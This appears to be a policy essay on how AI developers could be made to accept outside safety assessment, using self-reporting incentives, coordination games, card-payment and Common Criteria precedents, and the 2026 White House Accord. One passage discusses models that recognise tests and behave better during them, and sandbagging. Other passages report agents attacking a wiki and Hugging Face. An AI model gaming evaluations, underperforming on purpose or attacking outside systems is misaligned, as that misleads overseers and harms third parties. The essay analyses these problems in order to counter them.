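The law probably does not protect them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations. Bullock thought this was probably right, and it is reasonable as a general rule, because otherwise an employee could give trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But a contracted assessor has already agreed to keep secrets, so telling it more is less risky.

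The three researchers fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues less willing to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because the remaining staff do not know exactly what they are allowed to say. If a similar dismissal at Larkfield halved each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that an assessor heard about the flaw would fall from 65% to 40%. The loss needed to deter Larkfield would rise from about $61 million to $100 million.

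A contract can make it clearer what staff may tell the assessor. Larkfield would list in writing the subjects that staff may not discuss with the assessor, and promise not to punish them for discussing anything else. Before Larkfield could dismiss someone over a conversation with the assessor, an outside panel would have to agree that the person had broken the written rule. These terms would have covered a case like Korbak's, but sharing material with other companies would need a separate agreement.

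### Why owning up should cost less

A developer that has hidden a flaw may later regret it, but if the penalty is the same for confessing as for being caught, it will stay silent and hope to avoid detection. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how to reward confession without encouraging the offence. The penalty for confessing should be slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent.

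Suppose Larkfield would lose $220 million if caught, with a 20% chance of detection. Staying silent then costs it $44 million on average. If confessing costs $42 million, Larkfield does better to confess, but it still cannot profit from hiding the flaw in the first place:

| What Larkfield does | Gain, $ million | Average loss, $ million | Result, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the flaw at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
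| Hides it and never confesses | 40 | 44 | −4 |
| Hides it, then confesses promptly | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| Hides it and confesses only when about to be caught | 40 | 20% × 42 = 8.4 | +31.6 |

The last row shows why the deadline must be strict. Otherwise, Larkfield could hide every flaw and claim the discount only when an assessor was close to finding one.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of catching people who confess, and those people face less risk. A cautious company might prefer a certain loss of $42 million to a 20% chance of losing $220 million, and might still prefer the certain loss if it equaled the gamble's $44 million average. An AI assessor also learns about a flaw that it would have missed 80% of the time.

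A developer that made an honest mistake has gained nothing by cheating, so the contract can charge it much less, or nothing, for reporting the mistake. This would give developers a reason to report incidents like one Nolan describes, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and said nothing until independent researchers revealed it.

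### How American aviation handles self-reports

The United States has run a system like this in aviation since 1975. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report a hazard or their own mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA, a pilots' association, traces the system to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information.

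The reports go to NASA, the space agency, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes violations and people would be reluctant to confess to it. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and returns the slip bearing the reporter's name as a receipt. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, although it can still act on what it learns elsewhere. If it does find a violation that way, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

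- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA can still record the violation. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so nobody can use the system to escape punishment for them.

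The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the total number of reports at more than 1.5 million. This record shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Many pilots report because they want the protection, as the rule-makers intended.

Several of these rules suit AI. A body that cannot punish developers could receive the reports, ten days would be a reasonable deadline, and the penalty reduction could exclude deliberate concealment. Anonymity would be much harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report that a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face could only have come from OpenAI. An AI scheme could offer anonymity to individual employees, while companies would have to rely on the penalty reduction.

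### When nobody intends to cheat

An AI model might learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised emissions tests. Even if the developer signed every attestation in good faith and the assessor worked carefully, both could be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests.

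METR raised a related concern in its 2025 review. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, which the model might do without writing anything down. It also disagreed with Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would have little to gain by pretending to be less capable, because the model might be waiting for a better opportunity. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It thought serious hidden misalignment was unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but this reason will weaken as models improve.

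Penalties for knowing concealment cannot deter a developer that does not know its model is misleading it, and if the contract has no other penalties, they can discourage the developer from looking. A better attestation would state which checks the developer ran for this problem, including a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. The assessor should repeat that comparison on a random sample of the records after release. If the results conflict, the clean report should lapse, and a developer that reports the conflict within ten days should face no penalty.

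## Getting competing developers to adopt the same interface

Each week a developer spends on an assessment gives its rivals another week to win its customers. Developers may therefore each wait for the others to accept a shared interface, even if all of them would be better off under it.

### Why each developer waits

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) analyses this problem for standards that become more valuable to each firm as more firms adopt them. If every firm would gain from a switch and knows that the others would too, the whole industry switches. But if firms are unsure about one another, they can keep the old standard even when all of them mildly favour the new one, because none favours it enough to risk adopting it alone.

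Suppose Larkfield has one rival, Tarnbrook. The on-site review with the two-week cap on delay was worth $6 million to Larkfield, but that figure ignored rivals. Suppose now that it is worth $6 million only if Tarnbrook accepts the same terms, because a developer that joins alone loses customers to the other:

| $ million (Larkfield's result first) | Tarnbrook joins | Tarnbrook stays out |
|---|---|---|
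| **Larkfield joins** | 6, 6 | −4, 2 |
| **Larkfield stays out** | 2, −4 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so they could settle on joining or on staying out, although both prefer joining. If *p* is the chance that Tarnbrook joins, Larkfield should join when:

6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 2*p*

This is true when *p* is at least 50%. Two developers that each put the other's chance at 40% will both stay out and both miss $6 million.

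A public pledge, a large buyer or a legal duty can each get them out of this:

| Larkfield's result, $ million | Rival out: join | Rival out: stay out | Rival in: join | Rival in: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Larkfield has pledged to join, and breaking the pledge would cost it 5 | −4 | −5 | 6 | −3 |
| A large buyer offers contracts worth 5 to each developer that joins | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
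| A law imposes an average penalty of 5 for refusing | −4 | −5 | 6 | −3 |

In the last three rows, Larkfield joins regardless of what Tarnbrook does. The pledge binds only Larkfield, but Tarnbrook joins too because it can now count on Larkfield. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were only 3, Larkfield would still stay out when Tarnbrook did, so Tarnbrook could not rely on it to join.

A conditional pledge is safer for the developer making it than an unconditional one. Larkfield could sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough other developers have signed. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

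Farrell and Saloner found that communication between firms helps when they all want the change but can make inertia worse when they disagree, since a firm that dislikes the standard can discourage the others by saying so. Communication also fails if a developer gains more by staying out than by joining, even when its rival joins. If Larkfield gained 7 by letting Tarnbrook go through the review alone, no conditional pledge would hold without a penalty, because each developer would want the other to sign while it stayed out.

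### Choosing the friendliest certifier

Developers can also agree to be assessed and then each choose an assessor that suits them. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the owner of a technology picks the friendliest certifier whose approval would still persuade users.

Suppose customers will buy from a developer only if they expect its safety quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, to be at least 70. If they think a developer could be anywhere on the scale, it needs a certifier that rejects everyone below 40, since those who pass then average 70, and it has no reason to choose a stricter one. If customers already think a famous developer is between 40 and 100, that developer can use a certifier that rejects nobody. A developer they think is between 0 and 80 needs a certifier that rejects everyone below 60. The most trusted developers can therefore choose the weakest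 scrutiny, which is a problem if they also have the most capable models.

A common interface limits this by specifying what every certifier must examine, but it works only if someone also decides who may certify. Two older security standards show how much the choice of certifiers matters.

### Payment-card rules

In the early 2000s, each card company had its own security rules for merchants that handled card numbers. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB adopted a joint standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), without a government having to require it. The card companies' contracts require banks to make their merchants comply, and the banks include that requirement in their contracts with merchants. A merchant that refuses can lose the ability to take cards, and one that suffers a breach may have to pay for the resulting fraud and for replacement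 cards.

The contracts alone were not enough. In late 2006, Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards for getting their large merchants to prove compliance, and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each merchant that had not done so by the following autumn or winter. By Visa's count, the share of the largest American merchants that had proved compliance rose from about a third to 77% by the end of 2007.

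Staying compliant was harder. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55% of the organisations it checked between annual assessments in 2016 still met every requirement. The figure fell to 28% in 2019 and rose to 43% in 2020. These were Verizon's own clients, so the rates may differ at other companies.

There is less evidence that the standard made card data safer. The payment processor Heartland had passed its assessment before criminals stole about 130 million card numbers from it in 2008, and the retailer Target passed weeks before its breach in 2013. Verizon reported that none of the breached companies it investigated had been fully compliant at the time. That may mean the rules work when companies follow them, but investigators also look much harder for failures after a breach than annual assessors do beforehand.

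Shifting liability has a clearer record of getting companies to adopt a shared standard. In October 2015, the card companies began making merchants and banks pay for counterfeit fraud in American shops if they were the side that had not adopted chip cards. Visa later reported that this fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded. Total losses fell by less because some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent.

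### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The United States, Canada and several European governments created it in the 1990s by merging their separate schemes, so that a company could have a product evaluated once and sell it in many countries. It spread through government purchasing. From July 2002, for example, American agencies could buy only evaluated security products for national security systems.

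Laboratories now certify hundreds of products a year, but critics have long complained about the cost and paperwork. When the US Government Accountability Office examined the American scheme in 2006, vendors reported that it often cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars per product. The office accepted that independent testing had found some flaws and improved some vendors' methods, but found that the scheme lacked performance measures, so nobody could document how much security it had added.

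Much of an evaluation consisted of checking the vendor's documents, and the result applied only to the threat the vendor had described. Windows 2000 earned a fairly high grade in 2002, under a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP computers across the internet.

Vendors also chose and paid the laboratories. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University showed that someone with basic technical skills could record card details and PINs from two widely used payment terminals that had passed certification. They blamed the certifiers' incentives as well as the terminals' design, which is broadly consistent with Lerner and Tirole's model.

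| | PCI DSS | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the pressure | Card companies, through banks | Government buyers |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The merchant | The vendor |
| Cost of refusing | Fines, liability, loss of card payments | Loss of government sales |
| Evidence of adoption | Strong, though compliance lapses between assessments | Strong where governments require it |
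| Evidence of better security | Mixed | Weak |

Both standards spread because refusing them was expensive. Neither record gives much reason to think adoption alone produces security. From 2009 the United States moved Common Criteria towards shorter evaluations and specific tests for each type of product. This suggests that an AI interface should start with narrow, repeatable tests and measure from the beginning how many serious flaws they find.

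### The pressures on AI developers at the end of 2026

AI developers face both kinds of pressure, along with public promises and some law:

| Source of pressure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Embedded assessors with employee-like access | Damage to reputation |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (owner of xAI) | An external auditor or evaluator, an internal control team, board oversight | None in law |
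| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Early government access to the most capable models, for up to 30 days | None for staying out |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU; the code covers those that sign | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
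| California's SB 53 | Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and an account of how outside assessors were used | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
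| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 | — |
| Insurers and large buyers | Developers that want cover or contracts | Whatever the policy or contract specifies | Loss of cover or sales |

(The dash marks missing information.)

The American fines look small beside the payoffs above. Larkfield will join alone only if the expected penalty exceeds $4 million, so even a certain $1 million fine would be too small. If Larkfield had $1 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $30 million, and a 14% chance of paying it would be enough. Lawsuits could add to what Larkfield pays in either case. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable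 legal claims".

The EU has the largest penalty but leaves developers considerable discretion. Under the code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also lets "appropriate" access mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Meta declined to sign the code, although the Act still applies to it.

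The EU is doing more than the United States about lenient certifiers. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system that would test whether an evaluator is free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. In Lerner and Tirole's terms, a minimum score would remove the most lenient certifiers from those a developer can choose.

The federal government's own testing is harder to build on. The June order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The White House also shared its framework for vetting models before release only with selected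 companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to classify a list of hacking tests, but a framework that outsiders cannot read can't become a shared interface, because customers cannot tell who has met it and other assessors cannot use the same terms.

Insurance could spread a standard as the card companies' liability rules did. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, so a developer or its customers may need separate cover. The start-up AIUC links a certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, to insurance. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer the certificate alongside SOC 2, a report on a company's internal controls that business customers often demand, with technical tests repeated every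 quarter. This approach applies more readily to companies that sell AI agents than to a developer's internal models. Insurers also have an incentive to prevent only the losses they might have to pay for, which exclude most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### What the Accord adds

The six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports and see that problems are fixed.

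*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". This could happen, because a developer that pays for an audit has a reason to complain about a rival that does not, provided it can see the difference. But the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and that a firm could audit controls it had helped to design.

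At first the Accord had no dates either. On 3 December, the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

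Shared deadlines help with the waiting problem, because each company can see by January whether the others have hired anyone. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that has not yet chosen an auditor has four weeks, including Christmas, to find one, which favours whichever firm is available and asks for the least.

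The task force has some informal power. When it started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Developers also know that the government can act abruptly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how the administration used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access. Fear of such measures may do more to keep companies in the Accord than its moral force, but because nobody has spelled out the threat, companies have little idea what they would have to do to avoid them.

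### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

Sam Altman pledged employee-like access on 12 September. Mowshowitz noticed that when OpenAI announced its pilot, it presented the work as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord but clearly falls short of the pledge.

The limits critics complained about, on interviewees and internal messages, are part of the gap between the assessors' access and employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, but an employee-level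 risk assessor could rely on what a colleague said.

The Accord may have made the pledge easier to break. A company that has made only one promise has to keep it or admit that it hasn't, but a company that has also made an easier promise can point to that one instead. In the payoff table, this would be like reducing the penalty for breaking the pledge from 5 to 3.

OpenAI was probably cautious because it found the terms too demanding, or because it expected to get most of the credit while agreeing to less. Fear of going first explains its caution less well, since Anthropic had already given METR employee-like access in October. That put OpenAI in the position of Larkfield when Tarnbrook has joined. Anthropic's behaviour fits Farrell and Saloner's account of a bandwagon better, since a firm keen enough to move alone went first and a rival followed part of the way.

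### What competitors may agree on together

The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Competitors have to be careful at such meetings because the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

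A later case is closer to an evaluation interface. Dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, arguing that insurers might misread them and deny patients proper treatment. In 1986, the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the agreement was illegal because it denied customers information that dentists would otherwise have competed to provide. Developers that agreed to withhold the same records from every assessor could face a similar objection. Agreeing on the minimum each will show is much safer, since any developer can still offer more.

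Other joint terms carry different risks:

| Joint term | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A common minimum of access and a common report format | Low, if anyone can adopt it and exceed it |
| Shared reports of safety flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and product plans |
| A single approved assessor | Higher, since it excludes other assessors |
| A maximum on what any developer may disclose | High |
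| Agreed release dates or a joint pause | High, without legal authority |

Government involvement does not remove the antitrust risk. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, helps lead the task force. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices. Written guidance would give developers more protection. In 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and they could issue a similar statement about evaluation terms with little effort. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

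A standards body with assessors, customers and public officials on its board would carry less antitrust risk than a committee of developers. A 2004 law treats such bodies more leniently if they notify the government, but it does not protect the participating companies. Each developer should then decide separately whether to sign. A conditional agreement would need legal review, but it could be limited to safety assessment and leave each company free to set its own prices and release dates.

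### A low floor or a high bar

A standards body has to decide how much to ask of developers. Suppose there are ten developers. Three careful ones each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the other seven each have a 40% chance, so the expected total is 3.1 serious flaws. Black-box tests would find 20% of the flaws, and all ten developers would accept them. A deep review would find 70%, but only the careful three would accept it.

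| Standard | Who is assessed | Serious flaws found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| High bar only | Three careful developers | 0.21 |
| Low floor only | All ten | 0.62 |
| Low floor, with deep reviews for volunteers | All ten, three of them deeply | 0.77 |
| Deep reviews for everyone | All ten | 2.17 |

The low floor finds three times as many flaws as the high bar because it reaches the developers most likely to have them. It still misses four-fifths of the flaws, and its certificates could give customers too much confidence. Some of the benefit also disappears if the three careful developers drop their deep reviews because the floor earns them the same praise. The two levels therefore need different names, and nobody should describe a developer that meets only the floor as "independently audited".

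California's experience also favours starting with modest requirements. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53, which became law a year later, requires developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors. Illinois then went further by requiring audits, but gave companies until 2028. Insisting on audits in every state in 2025 might have produced no law at all, but settling permanently for disclosure would have missed the chance to require audits in Illinois.

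### Starting voluntarily or by law

The case for starting with voluntary adoption is that nobody yet knows which tests work. A law could lock in poor ones, as government purchasing arguably did with Common Criteria. Developers are also less likely to fight a test they helped design. Voluntary schemes can achieve a fair amount. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that its AI centre has completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including tests of unreleased models.

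The argument against the Accord is that the worst-placed developers can stay out and the others can leave when a finding hurts them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce the risks. Even the signatories do not treat the Accord as sufficient. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and the Accord's text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

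Several proposals would take that step. OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on 2 June 2026, a day after the executive order (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would build such rules on existing voluntary commitments. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill for federal oversight whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". But Congress had reached no agreement by the end of September, and Trump still opposed legislation. Australia has also proposed a law, so a developer may soon have to satisfy several governments with different terms. That gives developers a selfish reason to want one interface. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to cut the time spent negotiating each assessment.

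Laws and voluntary pilots suit different parts of the problem. A law can require developers to take part, set the penalty and bar unqualified assessors, none of which depends on the latest science. The tests should stay in a standard that experts can revise every year. New tests should be tried in voluntary pilots and become compulsory only after different assessors have used them on the same model and reached similar results.

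### Requirements that rise on fixed dates

The payment-card industry is a useful precedent for raising a standard. It published version 4.0 of its rules in March 2022 but let companies use the old version until March 2024. Of the 64 new requirements, 51 became compulsory only in March 2025. Companies therefore had three years' notice of the hardest changes, and none could gain by waiting to see whether its competitors would comply.

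An AI schedule could follow the same pattern:

| From | Minimum for large developers | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Black-box tests by a qualified assessor before each major release, with the terms of access published | Assessors can already do this |
| July 2028 | Outside review of internal records and staff interviews at least once a year | The first Illinois audits will be due |
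| July 2029 | Assessors assigned by an independent body, with repeat checks on a random sample | The body needs time to recruit and accredit assessors |
| July 2031 | Continuous review of training and internal use | The methods and staff do not exist yet at this scale |

Advance notice would reduce the cost of complying. Larkfield originally refused the on-site review because it was six weeks from release and could not risk a serious flaw turning up so late. A developer that knows about the review a year ahead can bring the assessors in during training, when repairs would not delay the release. If that halved Larkfield's cost from an adverse finding, the review would be worth $6 million to it. That is the same value as under the two-week cap, but the cap would let Larkfield release a model with an unrepaired flaw.

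The schedule would need to allow limited delays. An independent panel could postpone a step once, for up to a year, if there were too few qualified assessors or if repeat assessments kept giving different results. Developers could present evidence to the panel but would have no vote. Unless the panel postponed it, each step would take effect automatically, so a company that wanted to stop it would have to make its case in public.

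Small developers should have lighter duties, since Desai warns that an expensive process would shut them out. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York is a convenient starting point, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. A developer below the threshold should have to complete the first step if its model is as capable as those that large developers must test.

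Penalties should rise with the requirements and with the size of the company. If the penalty were 1% of annual revenue, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $10 million for refusing. A 50% chance of enforcement would then be enough to make Larkfield join alone. Once it knew that Tarnbrook faced the same rule, it would want to join anyway.
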